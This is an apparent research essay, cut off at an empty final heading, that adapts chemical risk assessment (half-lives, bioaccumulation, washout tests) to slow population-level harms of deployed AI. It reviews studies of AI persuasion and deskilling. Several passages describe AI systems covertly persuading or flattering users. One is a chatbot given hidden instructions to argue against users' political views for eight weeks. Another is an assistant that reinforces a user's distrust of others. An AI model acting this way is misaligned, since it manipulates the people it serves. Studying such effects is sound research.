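# Detecting Diffuse, Delayed, Population-Level Harms of Deployed AI Systems

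## What a diffuse, delayed harm is and why testing before release misses it

Developers test an AI system before they release it, and afterwards they and regulators investigate visible failures. Some harms would escape both. A widely used system might affect each person too little to notice, over months or years, and still do serious damage across a population. Chemical regulators have dealt with such harms for decades. Lead is the classic example. At the levels common in the United States in the mid-2000s, it lowered most young children's IQs by less than one point each, which no doctor could have detected in any one child, but the total loss was still millions of points. Regulators learned to catch such substances by checking how long they last and whether they build up, and by monitoring people and wildlife for years. Since at least 2021, a few scholars have argued that AI needs something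 similar.

### Definitions

A diffuse harm is spread over so many people that it is hard to see in any one of them. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, a 2026 essay on Substack, gives an example from hiring. An applicant can point to an outright rejection by software, but software that keeps ranking certain candidates a little lower slightly reduces their chances on every application, and nobody can tell which interview they missed because of the ranking.

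A delayed harm appears long after the exposure that caused it began. Deskilling would be an example, since someone who hands a task to a chatbot every day gets good results throughout and the loss of skill shows only when the chatbot is unavailable. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) lists deskilling among the risks of prolonged use and gives satellite navigation as a precedent, but it relies on other studies for evidence and does not measure deskilling itself.

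A population-level harm is a worsening of a rate or an average across a whole population. In *The silent accumulation*, Šucha (2026) suggests that years of exposure to AI-tuned feeds could lower a population's capacity for sustained attention, so that fewer citizens can follow a complicated policy argument to its end. He calls this a speculative hypothesis.

A harm can be delayed without being diffuse. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for language models optimised for well-being, describes families who watched weeks of growing reliance on a chatbot end in a call to the emergency services. Acute incidents, such as a leak of personal data or an answer that contains dangerous instructions, give investigators a specific event to start from. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, argue that safety work favours such incidents because they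 are easy to reproduce and to assign to a team, and they call the resulting blind spot "trajectory neglect". They accept that the categories can overlap, since a slow decline may include recognisable incidents.

### How a small shift becomes a large number

Suppose a questionnaire measures depressive symptoms, and scores in the population follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Clinicians count everyone above a cut-off as a case, and 5% of people lie above it. On a normal curve that cut-off sits 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. (The standard deviation is the usual measure of spread; on an IQ scale it is 15 points.)

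Now let something push every score up by 0.1 standard deviation. The cut-off stays where it was, so it sits only 1.545 standard deviations above the new mean. The share of people beyond it is

1 − Φ(1.545) ≈ 0.061

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z. Cases rise from 5% to about 6.1%. In a population of 100 million, that is 1.1 million more cases.

This shift would be hard to notice by looking at individuals. A random person from the shifted population would score higher than a random person from the original about 53% of the time. The proportional increase in the number of people above a cut-off is larger the higher the cut-off. If 1% of people were above it before the shift, 1.3% would be above it afterwards, an increase of 30%.

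This calculation assumes that everyone's score rises by the same amount. If one person in ten rose by a full standard deviation and the rest didn't change, the mean would rise by the same 0.1, but about 7.1% of people would end up above the cut-off. So we can't tell from the average alone how many people a change has hurt. Conversely, a technology that lowered every score by 0.1 standard deviation would prevent roughly 950,000 cases in the same population.

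Epidemiologists learned to take such shifts seriously largely from lead. People have recognised overt lead poisoning for centuries, but according to the review *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures*, convincing evidence that fairly low exposures reduce children's IQ came only in 1979. *Low-Level Environmental Lead Exposure and Children's Intellectual Function* (Lanphear et al., 2005) later pooled seven studies that had followed 1,333 children from birth or infancy until age five to ten. A rise in blood lead from 2.4 to 10 micrograms per decilitre was associated with a loss of 3.9 IQ points, and a rise from 10 to 20 with a loss of only 1.9, so lead seemed to do the most damage per unit at the lowest levels.

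Bellinger (2011) argued in *A Strategy for Comparing the Contributions of Environmental Chemicals* that calling a loss of a point or two clinically unimportant confuses the risk to an individual with the burden on a population. He divided the 25.5 million American children aged five and under into bands by blood lead, multiplied the number of children in each band by the expected loss per child, and added up the results.

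| Blood lead (micrograms per decilitre) | Children | IQ points lost per child | Total points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1.43 | 12,750,000 | 0.37 | 4.7 million |
| 1.43 to 2.10 | 6,375,000 | 0.90 | 5.7 million |
| 2.10 to 2.98 | 3,825,000 | 1.30 | 5.0 million |
| 2.98 to 3.80 | 1,275,000 | 1.73 | 2.2 million |
| 3.80 to 7.50 | 765,000 | 2.88 | 2.2 million |
| above 7.50 | 510,000 | 6.10 | 3.1 million |

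The total is almost 23 million points, or 0.9 of a point per child. The most exposed 2% of children account for less than 14% of it. By the same method, a child with a brain tumour loses about 12 points, but brain tumours are so rare that the loss across the whole age group is only about 37,000 points.

These figures are rough, as Bellinger warns. The slope he used came from a pooled analysis that covered blood lead only from 2.4 micrograms upwards, but nearly half of the total loss falls on children below 2.1. That half of the estimate depends on the assumption that the same slope holds down to zero.

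A later commentary, *Applying methods of the global burden of diseases, injuries, and risk factors* (Bellinger, 2018), connects the lead result to the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose's principle that many people at a small risk can produce more cases than a few people at a high risk. Rose's example was Down's syndrome. The risk for mothers under 30 was only 0.7 per thousand births, but they had so many of the babies that they accounted for half the cases.

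Rose also distinguished the causes of sick individuals from the causes of sick populations, and this second idea may matter more for AI. He observed that if everyone smoked twenty cigarettes a day, researchers comparing patients with healthy people would conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease, because the two groups would differ only in inherited susceptibility. They could see the effect of smoking only by comparing the population with another one, or with itself at an earlier time.

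### Exposure, dose, baseline and the four stages of risk assessment

Toxicologists have terms for what such a comparison needs: exposure, dose and a baseline. Exposure is contact between a person or group and the chemical or AI system under study. It need not be voluntary, since *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh et al., 2026) points out that people who never open a chatbot still encounter AI through the information and institutions around them. Dose is the amount of exposure, in whatever unit a study uses, such as minutes a day with an assistant or how strongly the assistant flatters. A baseline is a measurement to compare later ones with, taken before the exposure or from people without it, and Rose's town of smokers has none of its own.

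In 1983 a committee of the US National Research Council set out the order in which to apply these ideas, in a report known in the field as the Red Book. Its chapter of definitions, the National Academies' *The Nature of Risk Assessment*, divides the job into four stages. In hazard identification, assessors determine whether exposure to an agent can raise the incidence of a health condition. In dose-response assessment, they work out how the incidence changes with the dose. In exposure assessment, they measure or estimate how intensely, how often and for how long people are exposed to the agent, and who those people are. In risk characterization, they combine the dose-response and exposure results to estimate the expected harm to the population. Deciding what to do about that estimate is a separate job, which the committee called risk management.

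Researchers would need three kinds of study to estimate how many friendships a country could lose because of chatbots that tend to side with their users in quarrels. A hazard identification study would have to show that talking to such a chatbot can make people less willing to reconcile with a friend. A dose-response study would compare the effects of ten minutes of use a day with those of an hour. An exposure assessment would measure how many people bring their quarrels to such a chatbot, and how often.

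Extrapolating from high doses to low ones has caused the most trouble. Experimenters give animals high doses because effects at low doses are too rare to see. The largest animal study the National Academies committee knew of used 24,000 animals, and its designers aimed only to find the dose that raises tumour incidence by 1%. Regulators often worry about much smaller risks, between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000. Several mathematical curves fit the high-dose data about equally well but give very different estimates at the doses people encounter, so the choice of curve can determine the estimated risk. An AI experiment that exaggerates a model's flattery for a few weeks to get a measurable effect would have the same problem.

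The committee considered human studies the most convincing evidence but did not want regulators to wait for them. Long delays between exposure and disease, low risks and mixed exposures make such studies slow, so regulators who waited might learn only years after release that a new substance was a powerful carcinogen.

### What ordinary model evaluation measures

In an ordinary evaluation, a tester gives a model a prompt, collects the answer and scores it. In Red Book terms, this covers part of hazard identification, because the tester learns that the model can produce a certain kind of output. But the test has no human subjects, so there is no dose or outcome to record.

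*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of how chatbots behave in casual conversation, is a good example because it states its limits openly. It scores replies to an opening message and replies in conversations of at most five turns. In the longer conversations, the earlier assistant replies are ChatGPT's original replies to a real user. The benchmark therefore measures how a model answers at a given point in a conversation, but not how the model's own earlier answers would have steered the person there. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) reports that single-turn tests dominate existing benchmarks, and that even benchmarks meant to measure effects on people often score isolated responses.

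A hypothetical case from Li and colleagues shows how scoring replies one at a time can miss a harm. A user keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the distress, offers a plausible reading and breaks no rule, so a reviewer could pass every one. But over many sessions the assistant learns which explanations the user accepts and supplies more of them, which makes other explanations harder for the user to consider. *Affective AI Safety* (2026) makes the same point about harms that build up over many turns, and adds that the person affected may not be able to perceive a long-term harm either.

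Longer transcripts solve only part of the problem. Mitchell and colleagues contrast a single session in which a user mentions depressive thoughts with a trend in such remarks over many sessions, and argue that the trend gives a fuller picture of the risk. A log could reveal that trend, but it does not record what the user made of the system's advice or what their friends were telling them that week.

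Tests before release are also often too short to catch delayed harms. *SPHERE* (2025), a checklist for evaluating systems that people and AI use together, notes that many standard benchmarks run in seconds, while changes in behaviour may take days, months or years to appear. In short studies with real people, the novelty of a tool can also distort how they respond to it.

A developer could in principle run a proper trial before release, with real users and a control group. The trials that Mitchell and colleagues describe last between three and twelve weeks, which may be too short to detect deskilling. A trial would also need many participants. By the standard formula, it needs about 1,570 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviation, assuming nobody drops out. This is feasible for one outcome averaged across all users. It becomes much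 more expensive if the effect falls mainly on teenagers, or on one user in ten, and nobody knows beforehand which ones.

Some information about these harms doesn't exist before release. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) argues that risk depends on how a system interacts with other tools, people and institutions, which testing before release cannot fully predict. The paper points to the US Food and Drug Administration, which keeps monitoring a drug's effects in the population after approval and can add a warning label or pull the drug from the market.

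### Who carried environmental thinking over to AI

European law mostly relies on individuals to challenge harmful AI practices, but Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, doubts that they will. They may not know that a practice has affected them, or their loss may be too small to justify the cost of a case. Environmental law faced the same problem with pollution, which can cause delayed, cumulative damage while harming each person only slightly. Smuha proposes borrowing three of its mechanisms: public oversight with mandatory impact assessments, an agency that monitors effects on society as the European Environment Agency monitors the environment, and rights to information and to a court hearing that do not require proof of personal harm.

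Societal harm, as Smuha defines it, includes more than the harms in the shift calculation. She argues that when officials rely on software whose decisions they cannot check, the rule of law suffers, which harms even people who never deal with those officials. Adding up individual losses would miss this harm. She concedes that it is harder to measure than the damage from an oil spill, and suggests breaking an abstract interest like the rule of law into concrete indicators.

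Šucha borrows from environmental health and treats AI as a "mental contaminant". He focuses on systems that regulators class as low-risk, such as recommendation engines and predictive keyboards, which look harmless individually but reach people alongside dozens of others. He proposes describing exposure by its frequency, duration, intensity, the variety of systems involved and the age at which it happens. Effects might add up, amplify one another, or stay negligible until they cross a threshold, and each pattern would show up differently in data. Some of the evidence is thin. For attention, he reports mostly small to moderate correlations, many from studies of smartphones and media use. He considers the evidence strongest for dependence in decision-making, but much of it concerns satellite navigation.

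The comparison between AI and PFAS, the long-lasting industrial "forever chemicals", goes back at least to *Forever Chemicals, Forever Consequences* (2025), a Center for Humane Technology podcast with Rob Bilott, a lawyer who has fought PFAS manufacturers for decades. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* makes the comparison more political. In the 1970s, American agencies drew very different risk estimates from the same studies because they had chosen different extrapolation methods, and the essay's main claim is that whoever picks such defaults for AI will largely control the conclusions. That seems right, and it holds whether or not AI turns out to be harmful. The essay's prediction that some AI harms will "surely" accumulate at low doses is weaker, because nobody has shown that yet.

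Whether AI causes net harm of this kind is an open question. Li and colleagues say they do not assume that repeated use is harmful, and they cite studies in which people felt less lonely just after using an AI companion. Parikh and colleagues borrow the tools of environmental epidemiology "not to imply that AI is inherently toxic". A long-running survey of attention or loneliness could find a benefit or no effect. Šucha proposes starting with about three years of measurements in groups with different levels of AI exposure, and he accepts that the case for strict governance weakens if the groups do not differ. His hypothesis about attention would also be weaker if long studies found no change beyond what people's initial traits explained, or if the changes proved fully reversible.

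## Screening for persistence: how long an effect outlasts the exposure

If a chatbot harms its users and the developer withdraws it, the users may recover within days or stay worse off for years. Discovering the harm late matters little if they recover quickly, but if the effects last, people who gave up the chatbot long ago are still affected when somebody notices. Chemical regulators face the same uncertainty, so they test how long a substance lasts, often before they know whether it is harmful.

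### How regulators test a chemical

Many chemicals break down by first-order decay, which means that the same fraction of what is left disappears each day. A concentration that starts at C₀ falls after t days to

C(t) = C₀ e^(−kt)

where the rate constant k sets the speed. The half-life is the time in which the concentration halves:

t½ = ln 2 / k ≈ 0.693 / k

With a half-life of five years, a quarter of the substance is still there after ten.

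Under REACH, the European Union's main chemicals law, companies that make or import at least ten tonnes of a substance a year normally have to assess its persistence. The European Chemicals Agency's *Guidance on information requirements and chemical safety assessment* (2008) sets out the steps. The company starts with a cheap screen, the ready-biodegradability test, in which a laboratory mixes the substance with microbes and checks whether they break it down quickly. A substance that passes counts as not persistent. One that fails is only suspected of being persistent, and the company can try a test with conditions more favourable to breakdown or estimate the breakdown time from the substance's chemical structure.

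If the suspicion remains, the company works out where the substance will end up. A substance that clings to particles may sink into sediment, and one that evaporates may come down on soil. The company then runs simulation tests to measure the substance's half-life in the relevant water, sediment or soil. It compares the results with the limits in Annex XIII of REACH, *Criteria for the Identification of Persistent, Bioaccumulative and Toxic Substances*.

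| Where the substance breaks down | "Persistent" if the half-life exceeds | "Very persistent" if it exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Marine water | 60 days | 60 days |
| Fresh or estuarine water | 40 days | 60 days |
| Marine sediment | 180 days | 180 days |
| Fresh or estuarine sediment | 120 days | 180 days |
| Soil | 120 days | 180 days |

Exceeding one limit is enough for a substance to count as persistent, although assessors judge the weight of evidence and can also use field measurements. They normally decide whether a substance is persistent before assessing bioaccumulation and toxicity. A company that doesn't want to pay for more tests can treat a suspect substance as if it had failed them all.

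A half-life means little without a temperature, because microbes usually break substances down faster in warm conditions. *The criteria for identifying PMT/vPvM substances*, from the German Environment Agency (UBA), applies the same half-life limits to substances that travel easily in water and gives a temperature for each: 9 °C for marine water and sediment, and 12 °C for fresh water, freshwater sediment and soil.

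### Why persistence matters before anyone knows the harm

Toxicologists can only test for effects they have thought of. In *Why is high persistence alone a major cause of concern?*, Cousins, Ng and colleagues (2019) start from this limit and argue that unexpected effects will always turn up, and that persistence determines how much harm they do. If a short-lived chemical turns out to be harmful, a ban clears it from the environment quickly, but a persistent one stays for years or decades and can't be removed from an ocean.

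They illustrate this with a simple model of the world's air, surface water and soil. Two imaginary chemicals have half-lives of 2 days and 2,000 days. Emissions of each rise for ten years and then fall to zero over the next ten. The concentration of the short-lived chemical follows its emissions up and down. The concentration of the long-lived one keeps rising for more than four years after emissions have peaked, and some of it remains long after emissions stop.

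Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigeration, are a historical example of a harm that outlasts the exposure. Companies had been making them since the late 1930s. In 1973 the scientist James Lovelock, who had measured them in the atmosphere, concluded that they posed "no conceivable hazard", because nobody yet knew that they destroy stratospheric ozone. Countries later agreed to phase them out, but the ozone layer takes decades to recover.

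Cousins and colleagues conclude that high persistence should be sufficient grounds for regulation, even if a chemical seems harmless and does not build up in organisms. They call this the "P-sufficient" approach, and in 2019 they knew of no jurisdiction that had adopted it. Regulators would first phase out uses that are merely convenient, and they would limit emissions from essential uses, so the approach would not ban every persistent chemical.

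The paper's argument from past disasters is weak. It treats them as evidence that further persistent chemicals will very probably do damage, but chemicals such as CFCs are famous because they did damage, so we cannot infer from them what share of all persistent chemicals is harmful. The argument about reversibility seems much stronger because it does not depend on that share. However likely a mistake is, it takes longer to undo if the chemical is persistent.

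In *Identifying chemicals that are Planetary Boundary threats*, MacLeod, Breitholtz and colleagues (2014) describe a worst case in which a chemical disrupts a vital Earth system process in a way nobody knows about, nobody discovers the effect until it is a global problem, and the effect is not readily reversible. They find the unknown effect the hardest of these conditions to screen for, so they recommend ranking chemicals by how the environment is likely to be exposed to them and monitoring the vital processes.

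A popular AI system could meet the first two conditions without anyone being careless, since it can reach a large population before researchers have studied its slow effects. The third condition is easier to investigate. However, while a chemist can measure how long a molecule lasts without a theory of what harm it might do, a psychologist has to choose an outcome, such as trust in friends or mental arithmetic, before measuring how long a change in it lasts. So researchers can't measure the persistence of an effect that nobody has thought of. Testing many outcomes at once would help, but it would also produce more false alarms.

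### The washout test

The counterpart for AI is a washout test. Researchers randomly assign some people to use an AI system and others to do without it or use a neutral version. They measure both groups when the exposure ends and at intervals afterward. The difference between the groups at each later measurement is the effect that remains.

Suppose the groups differ by 10 points on the last day of use and by 4 points 30 days later. If the decay is exponential,

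k = ln(10 / 4) / 30 ≈ 0.0305 per day

t½ = 0.693 / 0.0305 ≈ 23 days

By the same rule, 1.6 points would remain after 60 days and 0.6 after 90.

The 23-day half-life is a rough estimate. Even if the first measurement was exact, a confidence interval of 2 to 6 points for the second would mean the half-life could be anywhere from 13 to 41 days. Detecting an effect after it has faded also requires a larger trial. A trial needs about 250 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.25 standard deviations. Once that effect has faded to 40% of its size, or 0.1 standard deviations, the trial needs 1,570 per group, plus replacements for everyone who drops out in the meantime.

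Researchers could also follow the order of the chemical procedure, starting with a cheap screen that measures many outcomes in a single follow-up after a week or two. They would then run longer trials in schools, offices or homes for outcomes where the effect had not clearly faded. The EU limits themselves don't carry over, because a limit of 40 days in river water doesn't help determine how long a change in opinion must last to be a concern.

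The choice of comparison group can completely change the estimate of how long an effect lasts. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment by Corbett and Tangen with 375 people who firmly believed a misconception about psychology. A third of them talked with an AI that argued against the misconception, a third had a neutral AI conversation, and a third read a textbook passage. Belief was 36.6 points lower on a 100-point scale after the corrective conversation than after the neutral one. The gap shrank to 29.6 points after ten days and 20.8 after two months.

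The gap between the corrected and neutral groups narrowed mostly because belief in the neutral group fell by 9.8 points, although nobody had argued with them. Belief in the corrected group rebounded by only 6.0 points, so the correction wearing off could explain only the smaller part of the narrowing. The neutral group's fall may be regression to the mean, because the experimenters had picked each person's most strongly held misconception and extreme scores tend to drift back. A fifth of the neutral group had also dropped out by then. Compared with the textbook group, the advantage of the AI conversation went from 9.8 points to 8.2, which is no detectable change. A half-life therefore means little unless researchers also report what they compared the AI with and how each group moved.

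### How fast AI persuasion fades

Persuasion has the best follow-up data. Costello and colleagues reported in 2024 that conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about a fifth, and that the reduction had not shrunk two months later. Later studies on other topics have mostly found that the effect fades.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with language models, and contacted participants from one of their three experiments again after a month. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) tested whether a five-minute chat with a bot from the other political side made people feel warmer towards that side, and repeated the measurement a week later. In a preliminary experiment for *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little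 effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot, which they instructed to present social media favourably to some of the participants. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had the longest follow-up. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, they compared how well AI systems, champion debaters and professional canvassers persuaded people, and 2,782 of those people rated the same issues again five to ten months later.

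The last column of this table gives the half-life that each pair of measurements would imply if the decay were exponential.

| Study | First effect | Later effect | Time between | Implied half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* | 0.46 standard deviations | 0.12 | 1 week | 4 days |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | 100% | 36% to 42% | 1 month | 20 to 24 days |
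| Velez and colleagues, social media test | 0.168 standard deviations | 0.101 | 3 weeks | 29 days |
| Corbett and Tangen, AI correction against neutral chat | 36.6 points | 20.8 | 2 months | 74 days |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | 12.9 points | 1.9 | about 10 months | 109 days |

The studies with the longest gaps tend to imply the longest half-lives. Differences in topic, model and population could explain some of this. So could selection, because an effect with a half-life of four days would be undetectable after ten months. But we would also expect this pattern if part of an effect fades quickly and the rest slowly.

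The ten-month result is hard to reconcile with a constant rate of decay. The estimated effect was 1.9 points, with a confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.3. With a half-life of one month, 12.9 points would have shrunk to about 0.01 in ten months, and to 0.4 even if everyone had answered after five. Extrapolation from a one-month follow-up would have put this small effect at practically zero. The effect of the human persuaders fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. In a separate experiment on charitable giving, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

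The worked example shows how two measurements can mislead. Suppose 2 of the original 10 points never fade and the other 8 halve every 15 days. After 30 days, 2 of those 8 are left, so the total is 4 points, as before. After 90 days, the total is 2.1 points, but the 23-day half-life predicted 0.6. Researchers need a third measurement, taken much later, to tell the two cases apart.

Reports that an effect did not fade also need to be read with their confidence intervals. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), a study of 400 people, a conversation with an AI raised a score for intellectual humility by 0.187 points, and the difference was the same 14 days later. The confidence interval for the change over those two weeks runs from a loss of 0.09 to a gain of 0.09, so the data are compatible with both no fading and a half-life of about two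 weeks.

In all these experiments, the researchers arranged the conversation. In their main experiment, Velez and colleagues instead gave people a general-purpose chatbot for eight weeks, with hidden instructions to argue against their views on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted. The subject came up in only about 3.4% of conversations, and views moved by 0.034 standard deviations. The effect was 0.099 among people whose conversations had given the chatbot an opening to raise the subject in the 24 hours before the final survey, and 0.059 among those whose conversations had done so in the previous week. This pattern is consistent with rapid fading, but it is weak evidence because the groups depended on what people chose to talk about.

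### Skills after people lose the AI

Someone who does worse without a chatbot may have lost some skill, or may just lack a useful tool, like an accountant without a spreadsheet. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues make this distinction and argue that former AI users should take the same unaided test as people with a different history, such as those who practised without AI.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments of this kind with 1,222 people. In the first, participants worked through twelve fraction problems, and some of the participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. Former AI users solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for the control group. But the analysis excluded people who had solved fewer than three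 of the first twelve problems, and weak participants could easily pass that filter with the AI's help. In the second experiment, the researchers filtered on a test taken beforehand, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. Each session lasted about a quarter of an hour, so the experiments show an after-effect but not whether it would last until the next day.

Bastani and colleagues' 2025 experiment in high-school mathematics, probably the most cited study on the subject, has the same limit, because the exam came only minutes after the practice, as Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues point out. Some classes practised with an ordinary GPT chatbot, some with a version designed as a tutor, and some without AI. Compared with students who had no AI, those with the ordinary chatbot scored about 14 percentage points higher in practice and 5 points lower in the unaided exam. Students with the tutor version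 scored 36 points higher in practice and showed no detectable difference in the exam. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues also recalculated the uncertainty to allow for the small number of classrooms (44). The interval for the ordinary chatbot's effect on exam scores then runs from a loss of 12 points to a gain of 1.5, so the data do not firmly establish even a brief loss.

Other results are mixed. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no sign that people did worse after losing an AI assistant, and those with less education did slightly better. But the follow-up came immediately and covered the task they had just finished, so it did not test a skill on new material. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked an AI for help with logic puzzles did worse once they lost access to it. But they chose whether to ask, and weaker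 solvers may have asked more.

People can also pick up errors from an AI. In an experiment by Vicente and colleagues, discussed by Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, medical students trained with a simulated AI that consistently misjudged one type of case. When they later worked alone, they misjudged 26% of such cases, compared with 1% for students who had trained without the AI. A follow-up that measured only overall accuracy could miss this, because the students who had used the AI did slightly better on other cases.

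In routine practice, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found that doctors detected adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies done without AI before their centres introduced it and in 22.4% of those done without AI afterwards. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of AI from other changes over the same period. The two figures also don't show how long any loss would last. A washout test would have some of the doctors work without AI for several months and track whether their detection rate recovered.

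Delayed tests of skill are rare. Liu and colleagues cite one trial, by Barcaui (2025), as evidence of lasting losses among undergraduates who had used AI in their coursework. Estimating a half-life would require several delayed tests, and the result would depend on what people did between them. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes deskilling as straightforward to treat in principle, by restoring the practice that AI displaced. If that is right, a doctor who goes back to unaided work might recover in weeks, while one who changes jobs might never recover. Practice would then affect the half-life of a skill loss as temperature affects the half-life of a chemical, so researchers would have to report how much practice people had.

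### What a withdrawn system leaves behind

A developer that runs a chatbot on its own servers can end everyone's direct use of it by switching it off. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone with a copy can keep running the model indefinitely.

In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues took Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with public weights, and added a second model that picked the most persuasive of at least a dozen candidate replies. This raised the persuasive effect of a conversation from about 6 percentage points to about 9, making the small model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. If someone published such a system and later withdrew it, copies that people had already downloaded would still work.

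An article written by a chatbot can also stay online long after the chatbot is shut down, and developers may train later models on it. Chemical assessors face a similar problem, and Annex XIII requires them to consider what a substance turns into as well as the substance itself. Cousins and colleagues give the example of decaBDE, a flame retardant that regulators classed as very persistent partly because it breaks down into other very persistent chemicals.

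Files have no natural half-life, but their use can decline as people move to newer models or stop visiting old pages. Researchers could track downloads, active copies or page views after a withdrawal and estimate a half-life for the exposure. The effect in people has its own half-life, which can be much longer or shorter. If a company switched off a chatbot overnight, its former users could still have weaker skills years later. A published model could stay in use for years even if the effect of each conversation faded within weeks.

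The second combination is worse than it sounds. Cousins and colleagues object to calling a short-lived chemical "pseudo-persistent" when constant emissions keep its level high, because a ban would still clear it quickly. Nobody can do the equivalent with published weights. The argument from persistence alone therefore fits weights better than effects on people, since a developer knows before release that it can't recall the weights, even if it knows of no harm. The benefits of an open model are just as hard to recall, so this is a reason to test more before publication, but not by itself a reason against publishing.

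### Effects that grow and trials that stop too soon

Some effects could grow after the exposure ends. A pupil who let a chatbot do their fractions work might finish the year only slightly behind, then fall further behind when algebra requires fractions. If the gap grew from 2 points to 5 over a summer and an autumn without AI, the formula would give a negative half-life, which is meaningless. A follow-up two weeks after the exposure would have understated the harm. Chemical half-lives have a similar limitation, since a cancer can appear long after the substance that caused it has left the body.

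Most of the AI experiments stop within minutes or weeks. In a longer follow-up, people in both groups will use AI in ordinary life. As the control group catches up in exposure, the difference between the groups can shrink even if nobody has recovered, and the effect will appear to have faded. Researchers can limit this problem by recording what AI people use during the follow-up, or by asking existing users to give it up for a time, as in a deactivation trial. They should also publish each group's scores at every measurement, because a single half-life doesn't show whether part of the effect fades slowly, whether it increases late, or whether the control group's scores have changed.

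Regular users rarely get a washout period. An effect with a half-life of 23 days shrinks by only 3% in a day, so someone who opens the chatbot every morning still has almost all of the previous day's effect when the next exposure begins.

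## Screening for accumulation: when small exposures add up

Whether daily exposures add up depends on how much of each one remains when the next arrives. Toxicologists measure this in fish by comparing how fast a chemical enters the animal with how fast it leaves.

### Uptake, clearance and the food chain

A fish absorbs a dissolved chemical through its gills. It loses the chemical through the gills again, by excretion and by breaking it down, and it dilutes what is left as it grows. In the simplest model, the concentration C in the fish changes at the rate

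dC/dt = k₁C_w − k₂C

where C_w is the concentration in the water, k₁ is the rate of uptake and k₂ combines all the losses. The concentration in the fish stops rising when losses equal uptake, and at that point

C / C_w = k₁ / k₂

This ratio is the bioconcentration factor. In the standard test, a laboratory keeps fish in water with a constant low concentration of the chemical, usually for about four weeks, and analyses some of them at intervals. It then moves the rest to clean water and measures how fast the chemical leaves them, which gives k₂. With k₂ known, the earlier rise in the fish's concentration gives k₁. If k₁ is 400 litres per kilogram per day and k₂ is 0.1 per day, the factor is 4,000, even though the chemical has a half-life of only a week in the fish.

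Under Annex XIII of REACH, a substance is bioaccumulative if its bioconcentration factor in aquatic species exceeds 2,000 and very bioaccumulative if it exceeds 5,000. The chemical in the example would count as bioaccumulative. If fish cleared it half as fast, its factor would be 8,000 and it would count as very bioaccumulative.

As with persistence, companies have an inexpensive way to screen for accumulation. They look at how a chemical divides between water and octanol, an oily liquid, because chemicals that prefer octanol tend to collect in fat. By one common equation, a chemical 10,000 times more concentrated in octanol than in water has a predicted bioconcentration factor of about 650, and one with a ratio of 100,000 has a factor of about 3,700. The chemicals that accumulate most also take the longest to do so. A chemical with a ratio of 10,000 approaches its final level in about five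 days, but one with a ratio of a million needs about nine months.

Animals also take in chemicals through food. The insecticide DDT dissolves in fat and breaks down slowly, so a small fish keeps much of the DDT from all the plankton it eats. A larger fish collects the DDT from many small fish, and an osprey collects it from many larger fish. If each of the three steps raised the concentration fivefold, the osprey would carry 125 times the concentration in the plankton. A test in which fish absorb a chemical only from water doesn't measure this increase, called magnification, so Annex XIII lets assessors add magnification factors and measurements from human blood, milk or fat as further evidence.

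### Mixtures of weak doses

Animals and people carry many chemicals at once. In *Something from "Nothing"* (2002), Silva, Rajapakse and Kortenkamp tested eight chemicals that weakly imitate oestrogen, including bisphenol A and some relatives of PCBs, on yeast cells engineered to respond to the hormone. The mixture had a substantial effect even though each chemical was at a concentration too low to have a detectable effect alone.

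The chemicals did not have to strengthen one another for this to happen. Suppose a substance's effect equals the square of its dose, and eight interchangeable substances are each present at a dose of 1. Each alone has an effect of 1, and adding the effects gives 8. But because the substances are interchangeable, together they amount to a single dose of 8, which has an effect of 64. Adding doses, after adjusting for differences in potency, predicted the yeast results well, while adding effects clearly underestimated them.

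Someone who scrolls a recommendation feed, consults a chatbot and writes with a predictive keyboard on the same day is also exposed to a mixture. Each developer could test its own product and correctly find no detectable effect. Whether the doses add up depends partly on whether the systems influence people in the same direction.

There is some evidence that different chatbots make similar errors. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77, compared with roughly 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, and all three models overestimated how often the answer would be yes. A person who checked one chatbot's forecast against another's would mostly have seen the same error again. These models are now old, and similar forecasting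 errors don't imply similar effects on other outcomes, such as loneliness.

### What repeated doses add up to

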